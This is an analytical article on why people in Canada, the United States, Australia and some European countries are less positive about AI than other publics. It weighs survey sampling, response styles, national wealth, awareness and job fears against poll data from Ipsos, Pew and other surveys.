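| Country | Benefits and risks, Melbourne (of 47) | Trust, Melbourne (of 47) | Excitement, Google (of 21) | Concern, Pew (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 4= | 7= | 2 | 6 |
| United States | 10= | 19= | 1 | 1= |
| Australia | 1 | 11= | 8= | 3 |
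| Netherlands | 2= | 5= | 5= (2024) | 13 |
| Belgium | 9 | 10 | 8= | not covered |
| Germany | 13= | 4 | 8= | 19 |

Canada is the only one of the six countries in the lowest quarter of every ranking. Canadians' answers are among the least positive in the world whether pollsters ask about benefits, trust, excitement or concern, and whether they recruit respondents online or by phone.

The United States and Australia are nearly as consistent. Americans come closer to the middle on willingness to trust AI, and Australians do on excitement, but both are near the bottom in surveys that use random samples. The AI Index's description fits these three countries well.

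The Dutch are perhaps better described as unconvinced than worried. They score low whenever the question is about trust or about weighing benefits against risks, but they are no more concerned about AI in daily life than people in the typical country.

The case for including Germany on the list is the weakest. Germans are unusually reluctant to trust AI, but they are only moderately below average on benefits and excitement, and they are among the less concerned publics. Their drop to 37% on the benefits question in 2026 could strengthen the case, although German concern would have to rise a lot to match American levels.

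Belgium scores low in every survey that includes it, but never ranks last. All of those surveys used online panels, so no random sample confirms the result.

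## How much of the gap comes from who is sampled and how people answer?

In the 2025 AI Monitor, the ten most positive countries (Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru, South Korea, India, Turkey and South Africa) averaged 71% on the benefits question, compared with 44% in the six countries. Part of that 27-point gap could come from how the polls were conducted. Some samples may not represent the country's population. Some respondents may also agree with almost any statement, avoid criticising technology their government promotes, or understand a translated question differently.

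### Connected samples

In countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand, Ipsos's samples are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. This probably makes those countries look more positive about AI than they are, since richer and better-educated people tend to like AI more.

Arithmetic limits how much of the gap sampling can explain. If a country scores 77% and the people Ipsos reaches resemble 60% of the population, national agreement would be at least 46% (60% of 77%), even if nobody in the other 40% agreed. That is still above the American score of 38% in 2026.

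But that depends heavily on the 60%. If the sample resembles only a fifth of the population, the country would match the United States as long as 28% of everyone else agreed. The lowest score in the 2022 poll was France's 31%, so 28% would be very low, but it isn't impossible.

The size of the correction depends on how much the missing people differ from the sample. In the first AI Monitor, high-income households were 7 points more positive than low-income ones in the same country. If the missing 40% were 7 points less positive than the sample, the national figure would be 74% instead of 77%. That correction may be too small, because even the low-income households in the poll had joined an online panel. If the difference were 20 points, the national figure would be 69%. With the same difference and a sample that resembled only a fifth of the population, it would be 61%.

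India offers a rough check on the effect of sampling because Ipsos changed its sample there. In 2025 it polled Indians on a separate platform, IndiaBus, according to the technical note published by Agency Reporter. For the 2026 poll, it interviewed 1,000 people online, all from "NCCS A", the top class in a standard Indian classification of consumers (Ipsos, 2026). Suresh Ramalingam, the head of Ipsos India, acknowledged in the press release (Ipsos, 2026) that the results reflect the views of people who are more urban and of a higher social class.

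| Share of Indian respondents who agreed | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 67% | 80% |
| AI products make me excited | 65% | 79% |
| AI products make me nervous | 65% | 63% |
| Companies should have to disclose their use of AI | 67% | 83% |
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 67% | 82% |

India's benefits score had stayed between 62% and 71% in the four earlier polls, so most of the 13-point jump probably comes from the new sample, though some of it may be a real change in opinion. Agreement that companies should disclose their use of AI rose even more, so affluent Indians may have firmer opinions about AI in general rather than just being keener on it.

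Comparing India's 2026 score with earlier years, or with a nationally representative sample elsewhere, therefore requires subtracting about 10 points from it. But the older Indian figure of 67% was already 23 points above the average of the six countries.

The most worrying evidence comes from the random samples that Poushter and colleagues used for Pew. Brazilians resembled Americans, and Indonesians were more concerned than Germans, although Indonesia came top of the Ipsos table. Pew didn't ask Ipsos's question about benefits, so the difference in wording could explain much of this. Still, the Ipsos scores for such countries could fall a long way in a random sample.

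### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Psychologists call this acquiescence, and it could explain part of the gap if it is stronger in the countries that look optimistic.

There is good reason to suspect that countries differ in how readily people agree with survey statements, whatever the subject. In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues describe a 2004 analysis of seven international surveys, each covering at least 34 nations. It added up how much people in each country agreed with statements on unrelated subjects. A high total probably reflects a habit of agreeing, since no single opinion would produce it. Estimates from different surveys correlated at 0.5 to 0.7, even though the questions and the people were different, so the habit seems fairly stable.

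Agreement was higher in collectivist cultures, where belonging to a group matters more. In a second analysis, of ten nations, people in poorer countries more often agreed with both of two opposite statements. Both patterns would inflate the benefits score in roughly the places where it is highest.

Smith and colleagues then studied 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. With ordinary agree-or-disagree statements, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that value harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence. When respondents instead said how much they resembled a person described to them, it was strongest in cultures that value self-reliance. So pollsters can't apply one fixed correction for, say, Mexico to every kind of question.

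The AI Monitor includes both positive and negative statements about AI. These are the average levels of agreement in 2025, calculated from the published figures.

| Statement | Ten most positive countries | The six countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More benefits than drawbacks | 70.9% | 43.7% | +27.2 |
| Makes me excited | 69.6% | 37.5% | +32.1 |
| Makes me nervous | 52.5% | 57.2% | −4.7 |
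| Companies should have to disclose AI use | 80.4% | 81.3% | −0.9 |

People in the optimistic countries don't agree more often that AI makes them nervous or that companies should disclose their use of it, although we would expect them to if they were agreeing out of habit. Across all 30 countries in the 2025 poll, the benefits score has a country-level correlation of about 0.96 with excitement but almost no correlation with nervousness (about −0.1).

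This doesn't prove that acquiescence is absent. People in optimistic countries might be much calmer about AI than Westerners, with a habit of agreeing that raises their nervousness score close to the Western level. But correcting for that habit would shrink the gap on benefits and widen the gap on nervousness. If the habit adds 10 points to both answers in the ten positive countries, the real gap is 17 points instead of 27 on benefits, and 15 instead of 5 on nervousness. If it adds 27 points, the gap on benefits vanishes and the optimistic countries are 32 points less nervous. As long as the habit raises both answers about equally, some large difference in attitude must remain.

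The survey Ipsos runs for Google is a better test because it doesn't ask people whether they agree with a statement. It covered five of the six countries, and South Koreans were 23 points more likely to lean towards excitement than people there, which matches their lead over those countries on the benefits question. Brazil's lead was 19 points, larger than its lead on the benefits question. So the habit of agreeing probably contributes little to the gap, at least for these two countries.

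Choosing the neutral option does seem to contribute to the gap. About 17% of people in the six countries neither agreed nor disagreed with the benefits question, compared with 8% in the ten most positive ones. Among people who took a side, agreement rises to 53% in the six and 77% in the ten, and the gap shrinks from 27 points to about 25. The six also look less hostile when neutral answers are separated from disagreement. In Canada 40% agreed and 40% disagreed, and in the other five more people agreed than disagreed, though in some only slightly more.

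### Do people in China hold back criticism?

The Chinese government promotes AI, and people in China may be reluctant to criticise something the state supports, especially in an online survey.

Researchers look for this kind of self-censorship with list experiments. They give a random half of the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half gets the same three plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has been asked to reveal whether they agree with it. Researchers then compare that estimate with answers to a direct question.

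In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) tested four common measures of support for the government in a web survey in China and found that self-censorship distorted all four. They warn that this could bias comparisons between democracies and dictatorships. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang also found that Chinese respondents overstate their trust in government, though a majority seemed to trust the central government even after correction. They found no evidence of real majority support for a more contentious change, the removal of the limit on presidential terms.

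These experiments concern the government, not technology. An opinion of AI products is surely safer to express than an opinion of the president, so any overstatement is likely to be smaller. Even if it were 30 points, around the top of the range for political questions, China's figure would drop from 78% in the first AI Monitor to 48%, still well above the six countries' average of 35% in the same poll.

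Chinese respondents are also willing to report faults. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 67% of those in the Melbourne survey were concerned about negative outcomes from AI and 51% had experienced or seen some. Gillespie and colleagues put the share who had experienced or seen them at 43% across all 47 countries. Chinese respondents stand out in their overall verdict. Only 10% said the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 22% of Indians, who expressed even more trust in AI. If Chinese respondents are holding back criticism, it is perhaps on this question.

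Self-censorship in China can't explain the wider pattern. The 27-point gap doesn't include China, and criticising a chatbot carries no obvious danger in South Korea, Mexico or South Africa.

### Do the questions mean the same thing everywhere?

The English word "nervous" may describe a milder feeling than the nearest Japanese word. Researchers check for such problems by testing measurement invariance, which is whether a set of questions works the same way in different groups.

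A scale passes the test's "metric" level if each question is equally closely tied to the underlying attitude in every group. That is enough to compare relationships, such as whether people who use AI more also like it more. Comparing national averages requires the stricter "scalar" level, at which people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in.

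The few cross-country tests on related subjects have mostly reached the metric level but not the scalar one. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Their scale reached only the metric level, so comparisons of its national averages need caution. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) reports the same result for a questionnaire about robots, given in three languages to 927 participants. Neither study covers AI products in general, but vaguer questions about AI would probably do no better.

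More often, nobody has run the test across countries. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, ran it on a Chinese version of an attitude scale with 920 students, but only between men and women and between academic subjects. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found more positive attitudes among Germans than among Serbians, but warned that the scales might not be comparable. *Conditional Values* (2026), an analysis of 24 national samples, found that its results barely changed when it dropped questions with too few answers in some countries. It adds that such checks "do not establish language invariance".

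In *GAAIS-J*, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) gave a Japanese translation of a widely used AI attitude scale to 3,689 people in Japan. They removed the statement "Organizations use AI unethically" because it was so weakly related to the other negative statements. They suspect that answers to it reflect trust in institutions as much as views of AI, and that this differs between Japan and English-speaking countries.

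The Ipsos questions can't go through the same test, which requires several questions about one attitude, because Ipsos asks about benefits with a single statement. But we can compare countries that share a language. In 2025, 53% of people in Spain agreed with the benefits statement, compared with 57% in Argentina, 58% in Colombia, 63% in Chile, 69% in Peru and 70% in Mexico. The Latin American average is 10 points above Spain's figure. Translation can explain little of that gap, though connected samples could explain part of it.

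The nervousness question is more suspect, because it may be easier to admit to being "nervous" in English. In 2025, five of the six countries with the highest agreement were Australia, Canada, the United States, Ireland and Great Britain, at 61% to 67%. The other was India, where English is also widely used. Japan was lowest, at 29%. But Pew asked about being "concerned" and also found Americans, Australians and Canadians near the top, so the choice of word is unlikely to be the whole reason. Scores also ranged from 46% to 60% among Spanish-speaking countries, so countries that share a language can still differ a good deal.

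### How much of the gap is real?

Gillespie and colleagues at Melbourne made the most direct attempt to adjust for who answered. They say that the differences between emerging and advanced economies in trust, acceptance and use of AI hold after controlling for age and education. Ipsos checked whether countries with younger populations were more excited about AI and concluded that median age was not the main explanation.

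Young graduates in the emerging-economy samples therefore can't explain the whole gap. But controlling for age and education doesn't make a sample representative. A 50-year-old in rural Indonesia who never finished school may think quite differently from someone of the same age and schooling who answers online surveys for rewards. The Melbourne team also reports only that the differences remained after the adjustment, not how much they shrank.

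Missing answers seem to account for 2 or 3 of the 27 points between the ten most positive countries and the six. Samples skewed toward connected people might account for another 5 to 15, judging by the arithmetic above and the jump in India. Acquiescence probably adds little, and nobody has measured the effect of translation. That would leave a real difference of roughly 10 to 20 points, probably about half the gap and perhaps more. This estimate is rough, and a random-sample survey that asked the benefits question in Indonesia or India could change it considerably.

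Large differences between countries are therefore much more likely to be real than small ones. Indonesia was 45 points above Canada in 2025, and no plausible correction would eliminate that gap. Brazil was only 9 points above Germany, and a more representative Brazilian sample might well have shown no difference between the two.

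## Are people in richer countries less positive because they are richer?

Richer countries are mostly less positive about AI, but their wealth is probably not the direct reason. Within countries, richer people tend to like AI more, and a few rich Asian countries are among the most enthusiastic.

The Melbourne survey's contrast between advanced and emerging economies also appears in another poll, so it needs explaining. GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll in June in which people in the United States and Canada were the most negative about whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by people in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most hopeful, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

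The pattern extends beyond AI. *Global Technology Climate*, a study by the German market research institute NIM, found a strong negative correlation between gross domestic product (GDP) per head and optimism about technology in general. So part of the gap between the six countries and India or Mexico may have little to do with AI itself.

### How closely do the scores follow income?

*Who trusts AI*, an article on Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research, describes richer countries as "consistently more pessimistic". The Ipsos data show a strong link between wealth and pessimism, but "consistently" overstates it.

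The table compares GDP per head with answers to the first AI Monitor and to Pew's 2025 survey. The correlations are calculated from the published scores and recent World Bank estimates of GDP per head, adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Survey and countries | Correlation with GDP per head |
|---|---|
| Benefits question, all 28 countries in the 2022 poll | −0.72 |
| The same, without China, Japan and South Korea | −0.74 |
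| The same, only the 16 countries with representative samples | −0.63 |
| Pew, share more concerned than excited, 25 countries | 0.30 |
| Pew, share more excited than concerned, 25 countries | −0.02 |

On the benefits question, income statistically accounts for about half of the variation between countries. Leaving out East Asia makes almost no difference. South Korea is an exception to the pattern, but China, which is poorer and very positive, fits it well.

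Connected samples could have produced some of this correlation. Excluding the twelve countries with such samples weakens the correlation but doesn't eliminate it, as the third row shows.

Pew's random samples show a much weaker relationship between income and attitudes to AI. People in richer countries are slightly more likely to be mainly concerned, while the share who are mainly excited is unrelated to income. This is partly due to people in India, Nigeria and Turkey who gave no answer, but excluding them only moves the correlation between income and excitement to about −0.2. The income pattern is therefore clearest when pollsters ask about benefits, so an explanation should account for low expectations in richer countries more than high anxiety.

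### The countries that don't fit

Italy, South Korea, France and Great Britain have nearly the same GDP per head, between about $62,000 and $65,000. On the benefits question in 2022, South Korea scored 62%, Italy 50%, Great Britain 38% and France 31%. The 31-point gap between South Korea and France can't be due to income, and both samples were nationally representative. France, which came last, is also poorer than any of the six countries.

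Singapore is a more extreme case. It is far richer than the United States, even after allowing for the foreign companies' profits that inflate its GDP, and in 2025 it was among the ten countries most positive about AI. Singapore wasn't in the 2022 poll, but adding a country with its income and a score of 70% would cut the correlation from −0.72 to about −0.35. A correlation that one country can halve is weak evidence for a general rule about wealth, although Singapore's income is so unusual that adding it would change the result more than adding any other country would.

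Saudi Arabia is about as rich as Australia, but it scored 76% in 2022, compared with Australia's 37%. The Saudi sample represented the more connected part of the population, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) classes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as emerging economies, so "emerging" in these surveys doesn't always mean poor.

Japan only partly fits the pattern. It is rich by world standards and scored only 42% on the benefits question, but Japanese people were the least nervous in the 2025 AI Monitor, and only 28% were more concerned than excited in Pew's survey. If wealth made people fear AI, Japanese people should be more worried.

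Brazil is the opposite case. Its GDP per head is about a quarter of the American figure, and Brazilians expect a good deal from AI, which fits the idea that poorer publics are more hopeful. But they worry about AI as much as Americans do.

### Richer people are more positive, richer countries less so

Within countries, the first AI Monitor found that richer households were more positive about AI, and Poushter and colleagues found the same for people with more education and people who spend more time online. If money made people wary of AI, each of these groups should be less positive.

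Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose a rich country and a poor country are each split into two equal halves.

| Group | Average income | Sees more benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rich country, better-off half | $100,000 | 45% |
| Rich country, worse-off half | $40,000 | 35% |
| *Rich country overall* | *$70,000* | *40%* |
| Poor country, better-off half | $20,000 | 75% |
| Poor country, worse-off half | $6,000 | 65% |
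| *Poor country overall* | *$13,000* | *70%* |

In both countries, the better-off half is 10 points more positive than the worse-off half. But the rich country is 30 points less positive overall, because even its better-off half is less positive than the poor country's worse-off half.

In this example, a pay rise doesn't put people off AI, and the people earning $100,000 aren't the most sceptical. Someone who saw only the two overall rows might draw the opposite conclusions, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy, which means treating a fact about groups as a fact about the individuals in them.

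The example also suggests why income might relate to optimism differently within countries than between them. The better-off half of the poor country earns less than the worse-off half of the rich one, so "better off" means better off than others in the same country. People who are doing well by local standards may expect to benefit from change, whatever their income in dollars. That would make the better-off more positive in every country without making rich countries more positive than poor ones.

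So the reversal doesn't rule out an effect of national wealth. But any such effect has to work through something that whole countries share, such as how much economic growth people expect or what they hear in the news, rather than through the comfortable lives of rich individuals.

### Do richer publics have more to protect?

In its 2026 report, Ipsos suggested that some publics want to protect the status quo, while others hope technology will change it. This is plausible because people have more to lose from a disruptive technology if their hospitals, schools and wages are already fairly good. Where these are bad, people may think almost any change is worth trying.

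The regional figures in the same report fit the part of the argument about hope better than the part about fear. AI products excite 64% of people in the Asia-Pacific region and 56% in Latin America, compared with 39% in Europe and 29% in North America. Nervousness varies much less. It is 65% in North America, but Europe (50%) is no more nervous than Asia-Pacific (52%) and only slightly more nervous than Latin America (47%). Europeans seem to expect less from AI, but they don't seem especially afraid of losing what they have.

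People can have this kind of hope even when their country is poorly placed to benefit. In *Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared optimism about AI products with an IMF index of how ready countries are to adopt AI, based on things like digital infrastructure, skills and laws. CSIS found that emerging and developing economies are more optimistic than advanced ones but less prepared.

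The status quo argument, that people with more to protect are less positive about AI, fails when applied to individuals. Wealthier residents of rich countries have the most to protect, but they tend to be more positive than poorer residents. Young Americans have had little time to build up savings or careers, yet their opinion of AI has worsened more than any other age group's.

The argument could still be true of whole societies. A well-paid German might like AI at work and still think the country's institutions are better left alone. But South Korea and Singapore are also prosperous societies worth protecting, and the argument doesn't explain why their residents are so much keener on change.

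National wealth also can't explain why opinion moves so quickly. Germany's benefits score rose and then fell back to where it started within four years, and how much Germans have to lose can't have fallen and recovered that much in the same time. At best, wealth explains why some countries usually score lower than others.

### The "post-industrial" account

Martin Bauer, John Durant and others noticed something similar in attitudes to science in the 1990s. They compared surveys from across Europe and proposed that there were two cultures of public opinion about science, one industrial and one post-industrial. *Two cultures of public understanding of science and technology in Europe* (Bauer, Gaskell and colleagues, 2000) gave the idea its name.

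The original evidence was more about how closely people's knowledge of science was linked to their attitudes towards it than about how positive each country was. Bauer explains in *The Vicissitudes of ‘Public Understanding of Science’* that people in industrial cultures who knew more about science were also more interested in it and more favourable to it. In post-industrial cultures, that link was weak or missing.

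The proposed reason was that people in developing economies idealise science because they can see it transforming their lives. Once a country is rich, science becomes an ordinary part of life. People know more about it, but they also start to ask whether research is ethical and who benefits.

Bauer adds that well-informed people vary more in their opinions, with some enthusiastic, some hostile and some torn. Knowledge therefore seems to make attitudes firmer and more thought-out, but not always more positive. Pew found something similar in Germany, where about half of adults have heard a lot about AI and more than half are equally concerned and excited.

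Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues later tested the theory on many more countries in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (2024), using a 2018 survey of 149,014 randomly sampled people in 144 countries, interviewed by phone or in person. They measured attitudes with three questions, asking whether scientists' work benefits most people in the country, whether it benefits "people like you", and whether science and technology will improve life for the next generation.

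People who knew more about science were more positive about it in every country except Morocco. The strength of the link varied between countries, so it may well be weaker in some rich ones, but it still held there. The test of knowledge was crude, since one of its three questions was whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine.

After allowing for education, knowledge and other differences, richer people were slightly more favourable to science than poorer people, and richer countries were slightly more favourable than poorer ones. This is harder to reconcile with any theory based on wealth. With AI, richer people are also slightly more favourable, but richer countries are not.

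Differences between countries made up only about a tenth of the total variation in attitudes to science. The rest was between people living in the same country.

Some researchers have extended the account to say that attitudes to science are most positive in moderately industrialised countries and more negative in the most and least industrialised ones. *Highly esteemed science*, a study of readers' letters in two Dutch newspapers, summarises this work but adds that most studies find Western publics very positive about science. They rate it above government, parliament and the press. Opinion on AI doesn't follow this pattern either. India and Nigeria are among the poorest countries in these polls and among the most enthusiastic, though both samples leave out many poorer residents.

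*Conditional Values* found that optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI across its 24 national samples, and one of the leading predictors in each. If people in rich countries are at least as positive about science as people in poor ones, that optimism should make them more favourable towards AI. Something more specific must then be making them less favourable, either suspicion of new technology, as the NIM results suggest, or suspicion of AI itself.

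### Have people in rich countries simply heard more about AI?

A third possibility is that people in rich countries have had longer to learn about AI's faults. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between GDP per head and the share of adults who have heard or read a lot about AI. That share is 47% in the United States and 12% in Kenya.

The link between awareness and concern is much weaker. Across the same 25 countries, the correlation between having heard a lot about AI and being mainly concerned about it is only about 0.36, so awareness accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in concern.

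| Country | Heard or read a lot about AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53% | 28% |
| France | 52% | 35% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% |
| United States | 47% | 50% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% |
| India | 14% | 19% |

The Japanese have heard more about AI than any other public in the survey, and they are less concerned than most. Brazilians have heard less than half as much about it as Americans but are about equally concerned.

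Comparisons between people within countries also count against the idea. In every country Pew surveyed, people who use the internet almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI. They also tend to be more enthusiastic about it. Young adults are better informed than older people nearly everywhere and usually more enthusiastic. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over.

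Surveys also measure familiarity in different ways. Pew asked how much people had heard or read about AI, which partly measures how much news coverage reaches them. When Gillespie and colleagues asked people about their own knowledge, the ranking reversed, with people in emerging economies reporting higher AI literacy than people in advanced ones. In the first AI Monitor, this kind of self-reported familiarity was associated with more trust in companies that use AI.

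Surveys in poorer countries overrepresent people with internet access, which probably explains part of this contradiction. People may also learn different things about AI from the news than from using it. Someone who often reads about layoffs and deepfakes could be well informed about AI and gloomy about it without ever having tried a chatbot.

### Do people in unenthusiastic countries avoid using AI?

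Optimism about AI tends to be lower in richer countries, but the 2026 AI Index reports that the share of the population using AI rises strongly with GDP per head.

The figures come from Microsoft's *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which estimates the share of working-age people who use AI tools in 147 economies. The paper adjusts anonymised usage data from Microsoft products for how many people in each country have a computer and how many use AI on a phone. Nobody was interviewed for the estimates, although Stanford HAI calls them "survey-based".

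| Country | Working-age people using AI, late 2025 | Agreed with the benefits question, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 44.0% | 41% |
| Netherlands | 38.9% | 43% |
| Australia | 36.9% | 47% |
| Belgium | 36.0% | 41% |
| Canada | 35.0% | 40% |
| Germany | 28.6% | 49% |
| United States | 28.3% | 42% |

France ranks fifth in the world for AI use, although its public has been among the least positive about AI since the polls began. Germany was the most positive of these seven countries in 2025 and one of the two that used AI least. South Korea, one of the most positive countries, had a usage rate of 30.7%, lower than Canada's.

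Stanford HAI notes that Americans' low use of AI is consistent with their caution about it. That may be a coincidence, since Canadians are at least as cautious and use AI more. The American figure is also uncertain. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, which Stanford HAI cites in the same chapter, about 53% used generative AI, nearly double Microsoft's estimate. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one company's data could bias their results.

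Countries rank differently again on AI use at work. In the Melbourne survey, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they used AI regularly, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Stanford HAI notes that these results contrast with the Microsoft figures and warns that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and educated than Nigeria's population as a whole.

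The two sets of figures can both be roughly right because they describe different people. Suppose a quarter of working-age adults in a poor country have the sort of job and internet connection that would bring them into an online survey of employees, compared with four-fifths in a rich country. Suppose also that 80% of this group use AI in the poor country and half do in the rich one, and that nobody outside the group uses it. The survey would then show higher use in the poor country, even though national use would be 20% there and 40% in the rich country.

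Misra and colleagues found that AI use among people with internet access in lower-income countries was high enough to suggest "substantial latent demand", meaning that many more people there would probably use AI if they could get online. Opinion in those countries may change as more people get online, because much of the population is now judging a technology it has never used.

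## Do fears about jobs and doubts about the gains explain it?

People's views of what AI will do to the job market and the economy match the pattern of optimism across countries far better than fears about their own jobs do. North Americans in particular are much gloomier about these wider effects. Fear of losing one's job is a common explanation for Western pessimism about AI, but workers in Germany, Canada and the Netherlands are among the least likely in the world to expect AI to replace them.

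### Will AI take my job?

In the 2026 AI Monitor, workers in Thailand (64%), Malaysia (60%) and India (58%) were the most likely to expect AI to replace their job within five years, compared with 20% in Canada, 16% in Germany and 14% in the Netherlands. If fear of being replaced made people negative about AI, Thais should be among the most negative and the Dutch among the most positive.

Across the poll's 32 countries, the share of workers who expect to be replaced correlates at about 0.9 with agreement on the benefits question. This is one of the strongest relationships in any of these polls, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if fears about jobs made publics less positive about AI.

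The Indian figure may not reflect the whole country, because Ipsos interviewed only India's top consumer class in 2026. But a poll with broader samples by Gallup International, an association of pollsters unconnected with the American company Gallup, found much the same thing. It asked 60,458 adults in 61 countries whether they worried that AI could replace their jobs. The samples were nationally representative in all but four countries, although people were interviewed online in 37 of them.

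Gallup International measures net worry about AI and jobs by subtracting the percentage of people who aren't worried from the percentage who are. According to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*, net worry was +40 in India, +36 in Indonesia and +33 in Peru, all countries that are very positive about AI in the Ipsos polls. In Western Europe it was −22. It averaged +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income ones and −20 in high-income ones.

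People can expect to be replaced without worrying much about it. The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026) reports Gallup International worry scores of only +2 for Thailand and +9 for Malaysia, though most workers in both countries told Ipsos they would probably be replaced. Both scores are well above Australia's −21. A score near zero can also mean that few people have a job to worry about. In Pakistan, 13% were worried and 10% weren't, while 52% said they didn't do paid work.

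American answers also vary a lot with the wording. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) found that about half of online adults in the United States agreed that AI might replace their job, about the same as in China, compared with two-thirds in India and South Korea. But in a March 2026 Fox News poll, reported by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, about seven in ten working voters in the United States were "not very" or "not at all" concerned that AI could eliminate their current job. Many Americans may think AI could replace their job without worrying much about it.

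### Why would people who expect to be replaced like AI?

The most likely reason is that both answers depend on how much people think AI can do. People who expect AI to transform the world within five years may foresee big benefits and also doubt that their current job will survive, while those who think AI is mostly hype will probably expect neither big benefits nor job losses. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. If so, a low benefits score in the Netherlands partly reflects doubt that AI will have much effect.

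People may also hope to get a better job than the one they lose. Malay Mail (2026) reports another Ipsos poll, in which 67% of Malaysians expected AI to create more job opportunities during 2026, while opinion worldwide was about evenly split. Many Malaysians must therefore expect AI both to create jobs and to take theirs. Ipsos's head in Malaysia attributed the confidence partly to a stronger currency and government support measures, which have nothing to do with AI. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, mention a South African interviewee who thought AI could replace them but would still make the world better.

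A young workforce could also raise a country's score on both questions. In S&P Global's survey, Americans under 35 were the most likely to think AI could take their job. But Ipsos found that median age isn't the main reason countries differ in excitement. A habit of giving positive answers might also strengthen the correlation, though it seems to explain little of the gap in optimism.

The survey Ipsos ran for Google in autumn 2025 provides a check, because Ipsos worded the question about job loss differently. Respondents could tick any of several things they would do in the next five years as a result of AI, including having to find "an entirely new industry or role". India (31%) and the United Arab Emirates (25%) had the highest figures and were also among the most excited countries. But in Nigeria, the most excited country, only 10% ticked it, the same as in Belgium. Across the 21 countries,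 the correlation between the share who ticked it and excitement is about 0.3.

The figure of 0.9 therefore probably depends a lot on the AI Monitor's particular question. The evidence still shows that countries where more people expect to lose their jobs are no less keen on AI. That doesn't mean the Thais who expect to be replaced are the ones who like AI most.

Fear of losing one's own job is also a poor explanation for the German fall in 2026. The benefits score dropped by 12 points, but only 16% of German workers expected AI to replace them, and they make up an even smaller share of all adults. For this fear to explain the drop, nearly all of them would have had to turn against AI in a single year.

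### What will AI do to everyone else's job?

Many people who do not feel threatened by AI themselves expect it to harm others. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten American voters thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates over the next five years, and only one in ten thought it would create more. *What is Work For?* (2026), a study of workers in four countries, found that those in the United States and Britain considered AI worse for society than for themselves. Stanford HAI reports that people in North America and Europe were more hopeful about AI improving their own job than about it improving the job market.

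This matters because the benefits question doesn't specify whose benefits count. A Canadian accountant who finds AI useful and expects to keep her job could still answer no because she thinks AI will put others out of work.

In the Google survey, Ipsos asked people to choose between two statements. One was that AI in the workplace will create new jobs and ultimately help workers, and the other was that it will eliminate jobs and ultimately hurt them. Ipsos also asked whether workers, and "people like me", were likely to benefit from AI. This wave didn't include the Netherlands.

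| Country | AI will eliminate jobs | Workers will benefit | People like me will benefit | Lean towards excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 68% | 55% | 52% | 34% |
| United States | 67% | 51% | 49% | 33% |
| Germany | 61% | 43% | 56% | 47% |
| Belgium | 58% | 64% | 59% | 47% |
| Australia | 57% | 62% | 62% | 47% |
| South Africa | 55% | 79% | 83% | 65% |
| India | 37% | 74% | 82% | 69% |
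| South Korea | 37% | 69% | 73% | 65% |
| Japan | 31% | 62% | 52% | 44% |
| *Average of 21 countries* | *50%* | *66%* | *67%* | *53%* |

Canadians and Americans were the most pessimistic about jobs and the least excited about AI of the 21 publics. A 2026 Pew Research Center poll of a random sample confirms Americans' pessimism about jobs. In that poll, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs and 5% expected more, even though people could also answer that it wouldn't make much difference.

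Belgium and Australia are less unusual. In both, the share expecting AI to eliminate jobs is 2 or 3 points higher than in Spain or Poland (55%), a difference well within the margin of error, and slightly lower than in Italy (59%) or Britain (62%). Beliefs about the job market therefore help to explain why North Americans are gloomier than Europeans, but they do little to explain why Belgians or Australians would be gloomier than Spaniards.

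Germany's figure on the question about workers is the lowest in the survey by 8 points, even though Germans are close to Belgians on whether people like them will benefit. Translation may be part of the reason. If Ipsos translated "workers" as *Arbeiter*, many Germans will have thought of factory workers, not office staff.

Pessimism about jobs and dislike of AI do not always go together, as South Africa and Japan show. South Africans were almost as likely as Belgians to expect AI to eliminate jobs. Their concern about job losses and heavier workloads averaged 7.5 on a scale of 1 to 10, nearly the same as Americans' (7.6). Yet they were twice as likely as Americans to lean towards excitement about AI. The Japanese were more confident than almost anyone that AI would create jobs, but they were still unexcited about it.

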